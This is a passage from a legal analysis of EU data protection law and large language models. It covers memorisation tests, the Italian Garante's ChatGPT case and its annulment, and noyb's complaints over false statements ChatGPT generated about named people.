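Whether anyone can obtain personal data from a model "with reasonable means" is partly an empirical question. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) offers a way to test this for one person at a time. The test, WikiMem, uses Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers maintain. WikiMem has more than 5,000 sentence templates covering 243 kinds of fact about people, from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions.

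The test compares a true sentence about a person with 100 false ones. For a birthplace, it inserts the real town and then 100 other towns, and calculates the model's loss for each sentence. This is the same sum that training tries to make small, so a low loss means that the model finds the sentence probable. A town like London would do well with any name, so the test then repeats the calculation with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". In effect, the score is:

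score = average loss with the scrambled names − loss with the real name

Staufer's full formula also includes a term for a neutral subject, "This person", but that term cancels out with the weighting used in the study. Suppose that the sentence giving Ms A's birthplace has a loss of 20 with her own name and an average loss of 23 with the scrambled ones. The score is 3, so her name makes the sentence about 20 (*e*³) times as probable as the scrambled names do. If none of the 100 wrong towns gets a higher score, the model has linked her to her birthplace.

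Staufer tested 15 open models, with between 410 million and 70 billion weights, on 200 people from Wikidata. Half of them had a large presence on the web and half a small one, judging by the page views, length and language editions of their Wikipedia articles. The facts were occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship, each in eleven phrasings. On the strict count, a fact is memorised only if the true answer ranks first in every phrasing. Three of the models show the range:

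| Model | Facts memorised, well-known people | Facts memorised, lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no memorised fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

If one successful phrasing is enough, Llama's rate for the well-known group rises above 80 per cent for every kind of fact. Random guessing among 101 answers would reach at most about 11 per cent in eleven tries. Staufer suggests that this lenient count may be the legally relevant one, because a person needs only one ordinary question to obtain the information.

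The results weaken the Hamburg argument about effort. Staufer had no access to the training data and checked the models against a public database, using a handful of graphics processors. However, a model may infer a person's language or citizenship from the sound of their name, and scrambled spellings probably do not remove that effect completely. Size was also a poor predictor of how much a model memorised. The 70-billion-weight Llama model memorised slightly fewer facts about lesser-known people than the 8-billion one, and Staufer suspects that Mistral's developers filtered or deduplicated the training data of their 24-billion model. This fits the Board's insistence on judging each model separately.

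Ms A may well be more obscure than anyone in the study, since even the lesser-known group had Wikidata entries. The study also looked only for true facts, but a researcher could use the same method to look for a false one.

### Personal data for one company and not for another

The law firm VISCHER rejects the Hamburg position but does not accept that a model is personal data for everyone who has a copy. It applies the relative approach, under which information is personal data only for those who can reasonably identify the person. The firm compares a model to a vault and the prompt to its key. A company that uses a model only to translate documents has no reason to enter prompts that would bring out facts about people, so on this view the model does not contain personal data for that company. OpenAI offers the same model to the public and has to expect all sorts of questions, including ones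 about people, so for OpenAI the model can contain personal data.

VISCHER suggests that even OpenAI only has to expect questions about public figures, until someone shows that users ask about other people too. This seems too generous, because people look up their dentists, landlords and job applicants. Ms A's letter would be evidence that they do.

The Court of Justice endorsed a relative approach in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular in Spain. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without having told the people concerned. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal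 opinions, and that the duty to inform those people depended on what the Board itself knew when it collected the data. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that the coded comments were also personal data in a recipient's hands only if that recipient could reasonably identify who wrote them. The case arose under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data identically to the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

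The judgment helps a business that keeps a model on its server for a narrow task, but it does little for the company behind Ms A's chatbot. Users type her name into the question, so they know whom the answer concerns without having to break a code.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, which was meant to cut compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In October 2026 EU governments decided to keep the existing definition and instead add wording on pseudonymisation, the practice of replacing names with codes. White reports that their text now goes into negotiations with the other EU institutions. The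 existing definition therefore still applies as of December 2026. The governments' text would also make it easier to use personal data for AI, and the campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes".

### Copies in copyright law, and a Californian definition

Two courts considered a similar question in copyright law within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs after simple prompts produced large parts of them. The Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were present in the models in reproducible form and that this amounted to copying, even though the models stored them only as probabilities. The lyrics were too long for the outputs to match them by coincidence. The court dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights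 by attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters.

In London, the High Court ruled against the photo agency Getty Images in its case against Stability AI, whose model Stable Diffusion generates pictures. British law prohibits importing an "infringing copy", and the judge held that a model that stores none of the photographs cannot be one. The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the Munich case, the lyrics had appeared in the model's output, while Getty had not argued that the weights contained its photographs, only that the developer had copied them during training.

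Under data protection law, a model's weights can contain personal data even if they hold no copy, because the information only has to relate to a person, however the model words it. One part of the Munich reasoning does carry over, the use of output as evidence of what the weights contain. But coincidence is much harder to rule out for a single date or a short accusation than for a whole verse, which is why WikiMem needs its 100 wrong answers.

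Since January 2025, California's privacy act, as amended by AB 1008, has specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. A Californian Ms A would therefore not have to argue about whether a model's tokens can count as personal information, but her rights would be narrower in other ways. The right to deletion applies only to information that a business collected from the person herself, so it would not cover text from other people's websites. The right to correction is wider, but requires the business only to make commercially reasonable efforts.

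### Where the false sentence about Ms A is

The firm VISCHER tried out a way to tell a stored fact from a guess by asking GPT-4o for the birthday of the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. At three settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, the model answered 9, 14 and 3 October 1987. A slightly different question produced 11 October. VISCHER concluded that the model contained a month and year for him, right or wrong, but no day. When asked about "Maximilian" Schrems, however, the model gave 11 October with a fairly high probability, so it seemed to contain the day under only that form of his name. A few answers are thin evidence, but the idea is sound and anyone with access to a chatbot can try it.

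The same approach works for Ms A. A tester could measure the probability the model gives the word "struck" in a conversation about her, then repeat the test with her name replaced by those of fifty invented dentists. If the probability is about 5 per cent every time, the weights contain a pattern about dentists and registers but no information about Ms A in particular. If it is 40 per cent for her and 5 per cent for the others, the model associates the accusation with her.

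Confusing Ms A with another dentist of the same name is an intermediate case. The information in the weights relates to the other dentist until a user mentions Ms A's town or practice and the system attaches the information to Ms A.

If no source contained the falsehood and the test finds no link to Ms A's name, the weights contain it only in the sense that they can generate it. Even this is arguably personal data. The EDPB refers to personal data that is inaccurate "because statistically inferred", and one passage of the Opinion requires that no output should relate to the people in the training data. If her name appeared in that data, even just in a conference programme, an invented sentence about her could prevent the company from calling its model anonymous.

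A model's ability to generate a sentence about a person does not show that its weights contain that sentence. A model will produce something about almost any name, including one the user has just made up. If everything it could generate counted as stored, it would contain data about people born after its training ended. VISCHER illustrates this with a simple program that pairs random names with random birthdays. The program contains no one's birthday, but it creates personal data whenever a reader takes the result to be about a real person.

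The chatbot's answer about Ms A is personal data in either case, because the definition does not depend on where the information came from or whether it existed before the chatbot generated it. The company processes that data when it composes the answer and sends it to a patient. The Hamburg Commissioner, VISCHER, and Nolte and colleagues all accept that output can be personal data, so Ms A can demand that the company stop making the false statement without first proving anything about the weights.

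What the weights contain matters more for Ms A's right of access. VISCHER holds that a request about the model's contents does not cover invented details, because they exist only in the output. For facts that the model does contain, Nolte and colleagues suggest that the company question the model about the person or let that person propose the questions. VISCHER adds that the company could search its logs for past answers about the person, which would show Ms A what patients had read.

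Even those who consider models personal data do not always insist on changing the weights. Pesch writes that removing one person's data can make it easier to extract what remains about others, so a filter may sometimes be the appropriate remedy. Nolte and colleagues also think filtering the output might be enough for some providers. But a filter works only while the provider controls access to the model. If the provider has released the weights for download, the dental booking website could run an unfiltered copy that still produces the sentence. On the Hamburg view, Ms A would have to pursue every such website separately over its output. If the weights contain the accusation as personal data, she also has a claim against the company that distributes them.

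## Italy's orders and fine against ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI in April 2023 to give people a way to correct false information about them in ChatGPT's answers. The order came more than a year before the Hamburg Commissioner and the EDPB published their views on what a model's weights contain. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Inaccuracy was among the Garante's first objections to ChatGPT, but neither the fine nor the judgment resolved that objection.

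### The ban and the conditions for lifting it

The case began with a software bug that, for nine hours on 20 March 2023, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. The Garante learned of this from the press and opened an inquiry that soon went well beyond the bug. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, recounts what followed.

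On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was using their data, seemed to have no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. The president also objected that ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, which made the personal data in them inaccurate. The Garante's account of this objection gives no example of a person ChatGPT had been wrong about.

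On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. The third required OpenAI to offer a tool on its website by 30 April through which people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, could request and obtain the correction of inaccurate data about them in its answers. If correction was impossible with the technology of the time, they had to be able to get their data erased instead. The Garante thus accepted that OpenAI might be unable to correct a false statement, but did not allow it to leave the statement in place for that reason. The condition did not specify whether OpenAI had to erase the data from its training texts, its weights or its output.

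OpenAI replied on 28 April, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again the same day. The company had built an online form for objections and erasure requests. It said it was still researching rectification, and that people could meanwhile request corrections through the same form or a dedicated email address. This did not fully meet the condition, because people had no assurance of obtaining a correction. The Garante later fined OpenAI for failing to meet a different condition, but not this one.

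### What OpenAI did with correction requests

OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023, and again at a hearing in April 2024, that it first tries to correct an error about a person through further training aimed at that error. If this fails because of the model's technical complexity, OpenAI uses an output filter to keep the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

If the first step worked for Ms A, ChatGPT would tell patients that her registration was in order. After the second step, it would tell them nothing about her, true or false. The second step would stop the harm, but it is closer to erasure than to rectification. The published decision has no figures on how often the first step succeeds.

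OpenAI handled erasure requests in a similar way. After weighing the request against other people's rights, it kept the information out of ChatGPT's conversations and removed it from the training data for future models. It also argued that personal data "dematerialises" once software has split the text into tokens. The Hamburg Commissioner made much the same argument three months later. The Garante recorded OpenAI's argument without ruling on it.

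OpenAI told the Garante that, as a further safeguard, its models learned only from information that appeared on the web more than once, which was meant to reduce the use of data about ordinary people. This could keep a single blogger's rumour about Ms A out of the model, but it could also exclude the only web page showing that her registration is valid.

The Garante also asked how OpenAI handled requests to rectify news reports. OpenAI answered that it tells users the cutoff date for each model version's training data, and that it was considering partnerships with publishers for current news. Telling users the cutoff date would do little to help someone acquitted after that date.

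### The Taskforce's view of warnings and technical limits

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in 2023, so every national regulator could investigate it separately. On 13 April, two days after the Garante set its conditions, the EDPB created a ChatGPT Taskforce to help the regulators coordinate. The taskforce's May 2024 report described the purpose of the processing as training ChatGPT, and not necessarily giving accurate information.

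The Taskforce did not excuse OpenAI on that ground. According to the Garante's summary, the Taskforce considered that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate whether or not they are, so OpenAI should explain that the model works with probabilities and has limited reliability. Such warnings serve the GDPR's transparency principle, but a company that gives them must still comply with the separate accuracy principle. The Taskforce also wrote that a company cannot invoke technical impossibility to justify failing to comply with the GDPR.

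Both points weaken the defence that OpenAI had sent the Garante two months earlier. The company had stressed that a pop-up window and its website had warned users about errors since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It said that no language model can be 100 per cent accurate, and that it was improving accuracy to make ChatGPT more useful, not because anyone should rely on it as a source of facts. It also cited a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest hallucination rate of the main chatbots.

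None of this would have helped Ms A much. Her patients could not tell from a general warning which sentence was false, and pointing to a low average error rate or the impossibility of perfection does not resolve a complaint about one known falsehood. OpenAI's procedure for individual requests was probably its better argument, because a company can at least use a filter that reliably blocks a known falsehood.

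The Taskforce did not decide whether a filter is enough when someone has asked for a correction. Its report also has little formal weight. According to an article for the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Taskforce offered only "preliminary views" and noted that the regulators' investigations were still under way.

### The fine, and the charge the Garante passed on

The Garante formally charged OpenAI in January 2024, and the charges included a breach of the accuracy principle. It adopted its decision, no. 755, on 2 November 2024 and announced it that December. The fine had three parts:

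| Infringement | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before launch, too little information for the people concerned, and no age checks | €9 million |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered in April 2023 | €5.68 million |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the data breach of March 2023 | €320,000 |

The total fine was about 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, to explain how ChatGPT works and how people could object to the use of their data or have it erased. In 2023 OpenAI had placed an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper and notices in two, but had not first agreed the content with the Garante, as an earlier order required.

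The campaign also mattered for accuracy, because people cannot use a correction form they have never heard of. OpenAI argued that it had received no complaints or requests between ChatGPT's launch and the ban, and that users had therefore presumably suffered no harm. But the Garante found that the lack of information had in practice made it impossible for people to exercise their rights. This seems right, especially for people who had never used ChatGPT and had no reason to suspect it could produce statements about them.

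The Garante made no finding on accuracy. It wrote that the legal question was far from resolved and that OpenAI's measures were still developing. It therefore classed the alleged breach as a continuing one, still under way when OpenAI gained an EU establishment in February 2024. The Garante reasoned that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was responsible for the charge from then on, and sent it the file. It also referred to the DPC the question of whether legitimate interests could justify training on people's data.

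### How Ireland became responsible

Under the one-stop-shop, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the company's cross-border cases. That regulator must involve the others, but the company deals mainly with one authority and should not face conflicting decisions. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, Meta, Google, Apple, LinkedIn and TikTok set up their European headquarters in Dublin, which made the DPC their lead regulator.

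OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, and a company without one has no lead regulator. It founded OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban, but the DPC did not recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. The Garante sent OpenAI its charges 20 days before that recognition and adopted its decision almost nine months after it.

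The GDPR does not expressly regulate such a change during a case. The Garante kept the infringements it considered complete before 15 February 2024 and passed on those that continued. For example, a failure to report a data breach within 72 hours is complete when the deadline passes. On this approach, the infringement is a continuing one if a chatbot keeps producing false statements about people.

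### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante had no competence to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge did not examine the other nine grounds or decide whether OpenAI had committed any of the infringements.

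The court relied mainly on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that move or create their main establishment. It acknowledged that the opinion is not a primary source of EU law but treated it as authoritative guidance. According to the opinion, a company that creates a main establishment in the European Economic Area during a case benefits from the one-stop-shop, and "any pending proceedings" pass to the new lead regulator unless a final decision has already been made. The court held that the Garante had opened its case lawfully but should have transferred all of it to Ireland in February 2024.

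The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing infringements, because paragraph 16 describes its subject in those terms. The court replied that the paragraph uses the word "mainly", which does not mean "only", and that the EDPB was merely describing the cases where a change of establishment most often matters.

The court also saw practical problems with making competence depend on whether an infringement was complete. A judge would have to examine the infringement before knowing whether the regulator could act. Companies could not be sure which regulator was responsible, and one case could be divided between two countries, as this one had been. The court also noted that other regulators with cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

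The law firm ADVANT Nctm's commentary *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) largely supports this reasoning. It grants that the Garante's position had some internal logic but sees an advantage in an objective test based on dates. It expects the DPC to take up the alleged infringements, so that the case "merely changes hands".

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland has competence over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any Irish establishment. They argue that the court explained why the Garante lost competence but not how Ireland could gain it. If they are right, there may be no regulator that can punish OpenAI for what it did around ChatGPT's launch.

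Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and faces parallel investigations by about a dozen European regulators. If DeepSeek got an EU office recognised a month before one of those regulators fined it, that fine and all the pending cases would fail under the Rome court's reasoning. Yet the regulator in the office's country might have no power over DeepSeek's earlier conduct in other countries. They suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

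The words "any pending proceedings" support the court's reading, and a test based on dates is easier to apply. But paragraph 16 also says that a change of establishment can arise only if the infringement extends over some time, which fits the Garante's reading better than the court allowed. The court left the critics' main question largely unanswered, because its only real support for Ireland's competence over completed infringements was the opinion itself. ADVANT Nctm's advice to companies gives the critics' concern some support, because it calls the choice of country and the speed of recognition "a strategic lever for risk management".

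The dispute matters less for accuracy. The Garante and the court agreed that the Irish regulator, the DPC, was responsible for continuing infringements, and the gap that Christakis and Monga describe concerns conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If ChatGPT still makes false statements about people in Ms A's position, the DPC can act on what has happened since February 2024.

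### What is left on accuracy

No appeal by the Garante has come to light. As of late November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ended with the annulment. A notice on the Garante's website describes the decision as "temporarily removed" because of the judgment, which leaves open whether the regulator expects to restore it.

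The most tangible results are the changes OpenAI made in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum article credits the ban with a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and age checks, all within weeks. For people in Ms A's position, the important addition was a way for non-users to object and request erasure, since they previously had no way to opt out. The judgment annulled the 2024 decision but not the April 2023 order, in which the regulator had asked for correction or erasure. However, that order set conditions for suspending a provisional ban and did not establish that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle.

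The Taskforce's views on warnings and technical impossibility also still stand, though no regulator has yet applied them in a final decision against OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch period. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, a representative of another EU regulator announced shortly after the Italian fine that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently, but it never did. The DPC now has the accuracy charge, along with individual complaints about false statements in ChatGPT's answers.

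## Two complaints against OpenAI over a birth date and an invented murder conviction

Two of the individual complaints now with the DPC come from noyb, a campaign group in Vienna that takes data protection cases to regulators on people's behalf. In one, ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for a public figure. In the other, it told a father that he had murdered two of his sons. Both raise the question of accuracy that the Garante passed on to Ireland.

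### The wrong birthday

On 29 April 2024, noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI with Austria's regulator, the DSB, without naming the man concerned. Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, identified him as noyb's founder, Max Schrems, who confirmed it. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for him instead of saying it lacked the data.

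Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the birth date, and to tell him what data it processed about him. OpenAI replied that accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research" and that it could not correct the date. It could block prompts that contained his name, but that would also stop ChatGPT from telling people anything else about him. *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) quotes noyb's account that OpenAI refused to do this because Schrems is a public figure, so in OpenAI's view a block would violate its own freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed.

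According to noyb, OpenAI responded to the access request but disclosed nothing about the data it processed, their sources or their recipients. The group argues that a company can at least keep records of its training data and so have some idea of where a statement came from.

The complaint, as Christakis summarises it, alleges that OpenAI breached the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) and the access rules in Articles 12(3) and 15. The group asked the DSB to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, order it to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and impose a fine.

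OpenAI's refusal is hard to reconcile with its statement to the Garante that it tries further training before using a filter. It may have tried further training for Schrems's birthday and failed, but noyb mentions no attempt.

On Häuselmann and Custers' reading of the right to rectification, Schrems would also have to give OpenAI his real date of birth, which ChatGPT could then repeat to anyone who asked. Erasing the wrong date needs no replacement. It would be enough for ChatGPT to say that it doesn't know his birthday, and the rest of his biography would stay intact.

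### The Polish researcher's biography

Lukasz Olejnik, a Polish security and privacy researcher, had run into the same problem a year earlier. ChatGPT wrote a biography of him that gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers, and in another answer it credited him with articles he had not written. On 27 March 2023 he asked OpenAI to correct the entry about the paper and to send him all the information it had about him.

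His lawyer describes what followed in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Gawronski, 2023). OpenAI first treated the request as settled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name, which he had not asked for. In an email of 18 April, it wrote that it was "unable to change the information" but offered to stop ChatGPT from generating his name, which he had not asked for either.

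Olejnik complained to Poland's regulator, UODO, on 29 August 2023. Gawronski classes the block that stopped ChatGPT from mentioning Olejnik as a restriction of processing under Article 18. He argues that it was not a rectification, because nothing had become more accurate, or an erasure, because OpenAI still had the data. This seems right, and it shows how poorly the remedy fitted the error, since a researcher who wants a paper's title corrected gains little if ChatGPT can no longer mention him at all.

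OpenAI also gave little detail in response to the access request. It named only the internet and third parties it had vetted as sources of its training data. It listed recipients by general category, although the Court of Justice had held in January 2023 that a company must name the actual recipients where it can identify them. Gawronski adds that people who ask ChatGPT about Olejnik are recipients too, and that OpenAI should at least have listed them as a category.

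One part of the complaint rests on weak evidence. Olejnik asked ChatGPT how it had concluded that he was male, and it described an analysis of photos and biographical sources. Gawronski treats this description as a record of what the system did. But a model's explanation of its own answer is also generated text, and it can be wrong, as the title of the paper was.

Olejnik asked UODO to make OpenAI answer both requests and hand over its data protection impact assessment, the document in which a company assesses the risks of its data processing in advance. He did not ask for a fine. Gawronski wrote in a follow-up letter that November, *OpenAI GDPR Complaint supplement* (2023), that his client cared more about how OpenAI would protect data in future than about proving past violations. He urged the regulator to find out whether OpenAI had ever studied a correction module, output filters or unlearning.

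By then UODO had announced in *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023) that it would question OpenAI, and had predicted a difficult case. No decision is known to have followed. The Cross-Border Data Forum article suggests that several of the national investigations may have been absorbed or frozen because of OpenAI's move to Ireland.

### The invented murders

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or been in the news, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had tried to murder a third. It also said that the two boys had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. None of this happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between the sons in the answer was close to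 the real one.

He complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area.

The true details identify Holmen and make the story more believable. It is less clear whether they came from the model's weights. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and ChatGPT had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". The group acknowledged to the BBC that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer about his children. The differences between the stories suggest guessing more than memory. Trondheim is also a fairly likely guess for a Norwegian name, because it is one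 of Norway's largest cities. Asking the same question about a few dozen invented Norwegians would have helped settle this. The complaint doesn't depend on where the details came from, because the answer was false either way.

The only breach that noyb alleges in this case is of Article 5(1)(d). It asks the regulator for four things:

- an order to delete the defamatory output
- an order to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, so that it produces accurate results about Holmen
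- a temporary restriction on processing his data during the investigation
- a fine

An order to delete the output would do little by itself, because it would remove only the answer in a saved conversation, and the danger to Holmen is that somebody else asks the same question and gets a similar answer. Fine-tuning addresses that danger, but it is not obvious what the training examples should say. Examples stating that Holmen is not a murderer would put his name next to the accusation again, and examples about his real family would give the model more personal data about a private man. The best result is probably for the model to answer that it has no information about him.

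### The warning under the chat window

ChatGPT's interface warned Holmen that it "can make mistakes" and told him to check important information. noyb's lawyers reply in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that all of it may be untrue. The EDPB's ChatGPT Taskforce took a similar view in 2024. Christakis is more sympathetic and regards such notices as "explainers" of how the system works.

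These explanations may well be useful, but they do little for Holmen. He told noyb he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it, since some people think there is "no smoke without fire". The advice to check answers works much better for a film star's birthday. A reader who checks the claim about Holmen will find no article saying that he did not kill his children, because nobody writes such articles.

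OpenAI concedes in its terms that output "may not always be accurate", and noyb overreaches by reading this as a statement that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. That conclusion follows only if the principle forbids every error.

### After ChatGPT began to search the web

By the time of the Norwegian complaint, ChatGPT had started searching the web when users asked about a person, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned an older version, which it had since improved by adding search.

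noyb argues that this does not resolve the matter, because the false data may still be in the model and the GDPR covers data that a company holds internally as well as data it shares. That argument depends on the model's weights containing the story. If ChatGPT invented it when asked, from a Norwegian name and a pattern common in crime reports, there may be nothing about Holmen left to remove.

The group also worries that Holmen's own chat could have put the murder story into a later model's training data, because OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations by default. OpenAI should be able to check this, since it knows which conversations belong to which account.

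Search also doesn't help where a business uses the old model without a browsing tool. OpenAI introduced search for all users, not in response to Holmen, so it doesn't explain why he got a template reply when he reported an invented murder conviction. The published complaint redacts the date he wrote to OpenAI, so readers can't tell how long OpenAI knew of the falsehood before search hid it.

### How the complaints reached Dublin

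Olejnik and noyb both tried to keep their cases away from Ireland. Gawronski relied on a 2019 decision in which the French regulator fined Google itself, reasoning that Google's Irish office had no power to decide how the company processed data. In the Norwegian complaint, noyb made the same argument about OpenAI's Dublin company, saying that the real decisions about the model came from San Francisco. The Dublin company had opened in September 2023 in a shared office, and a LinkedIn search turned up 22 employees, most in sales and customer support. The group therefore named only the American company in its complaint, and wrote that the Irish office was probably there to let OpenAI "sneak under" the DPC's "protection by inaction".

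The regulators were not persuaded. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported that OpenAI made its Irish company the provider of ChatGPT for users in the European Economic Area on 15 February 2024. Both of noyb's complaints came after that change.

The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records the progress of the Austrian case. In May 2024 the DSB tried to broker a settlement and said it would otherwise send the complaint to Ireland. A month later OpenAI sent Schrems a new reply to his access request, which noyb still considered incomplete. On 22 July the DSB sent a notice about a settlement, with two weeks to challenge it, and noyb responded on 5 August, the last day. In September the DSB concluded that the case was not solely Austria's to handle. The DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025.

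Holmen's case moved faster, and by 30 June 2025 the DPC was the lead regulator there too, according to noyb's page on the case. In November 2026 the complaint was still pending and the page had no later entry. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* listed Schrems's complaint as still pending in October 2026, two years and five months after filing. No decision in either case has come to light since.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has given little public indication of its views on accuracy. In September 2026 it published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report on five years of supervising AI products. The report has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification. It covers voluntary talks between the regulator and companies rather than complaints, so the omission is only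 weak evidence of the DPC's priorities.

### A Dutch complaint that ended in silence

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has closed at least one complaint against OpenAI from someone who wanted to know what the company held about them. The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), dated 9 May 2025, does not name the person. In June 2023 they asked OpenAI for, among other things, a copy of all their personal data in its training sets and the names of the third parties it came from. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch regulator that October. The Dutch regulator sent the file to the DPC in April 2024, and the DPC wrote to OpenAI almost six months later.

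In October 2024 OpenAI sent the person a copy of the personal data it held and some information about training. The person replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied because OpenAI's system did not make their data easily accessible. They also raised their right to object to training.

OpenAI then explained that its training data was unstructured and, unlike a search engine's data, had no index for finding everything about one individual. It could search for a specific identifier that it had verified, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage that mentioned the person. It had searched for this person's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

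The DPC considered that this appeared to resolve the dispute and asked the person to reply by a deadline if they disagreed. The person did not reply, and the DPC recorded the complaint as amicably resolved "in its entirety", which counts as a withdrawal under Irish law.

The evidence that the person agreed is weak, because they had objected in writing to OpenAI's first answer and the DPC inferred their consent to the second from silence. On the other hand, they had received a copy of their data and a promise about future training, and they could have kept the case open with one more email. The record contains no finding on whether OpenAI's answer satisfied the right of access, so the outcome does not bind anyone in a later case.

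OpenAI's explanation is nevertheless the most detailed public account of what an access request to it can achieve, but it gives Ms A little reassurance. The record mentions no search by name, yet a blogger who wrote that Ms A had lost her licence would have used her name, not her email address. OpenAI has a fair reason to be careful with such a search, since it could send her pages about a different dentist, but adding her town and profession would narrow the results a good deal. The record also mentions no test of what the model outputs about the person, and those outputs are Ms A's problem. The promised filter would help only with future models.

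Schrems's and Holmen's complaints are less likely to lapse in this way, because lawyers represent both men and have already met one settlement deadline.

### Whether every false statement is a breach

The main legal objection to the complaints, set out by Mikołaj Barczentewicz in *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, is that a false output does not in itself break the law. He says some privacy activists conclude that language models are illegal in the EU. In his account, they reason that the models can produce false statements about people, that at least some of these breach the accuracy principle, and that a provider could therefore operate lawfully only by making such statements technically impossible, which nobody can do.

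Barczentewicz rejects the third step. He argues that the duty of accuracy cannot be absolute because the rights to privacy and data protection are not absolute. He thinks a provider breaches the GDPR only if it fails to take proportionate measures, within its powers and capabilities, to reduce the risk of false statements. The Court of Justice treated search engines this way in 2014, when it took account of what their operators could do.

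Barczentewicz thinks that how much one can demand of language models depends on what they are for. If they are mainly creative tools, their output may not be expression that is true or false, and the accuracy duty might not apply to it directly. But society would then lose little from stricter limits on what they produce about people. If they are tools for finding information, accuracy matters more, but so does the public's access to that information, and he thinks regulators should be lenient while the technology matures. He prefers the second view because people already use chatbots like search engines.

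His conclusion about the third step is sound. Some of noyb's language is open to the objection. For example, one of its lawyers said that a system which cannot produce accurate results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals", which, taken literally, would also rule out newspapers.

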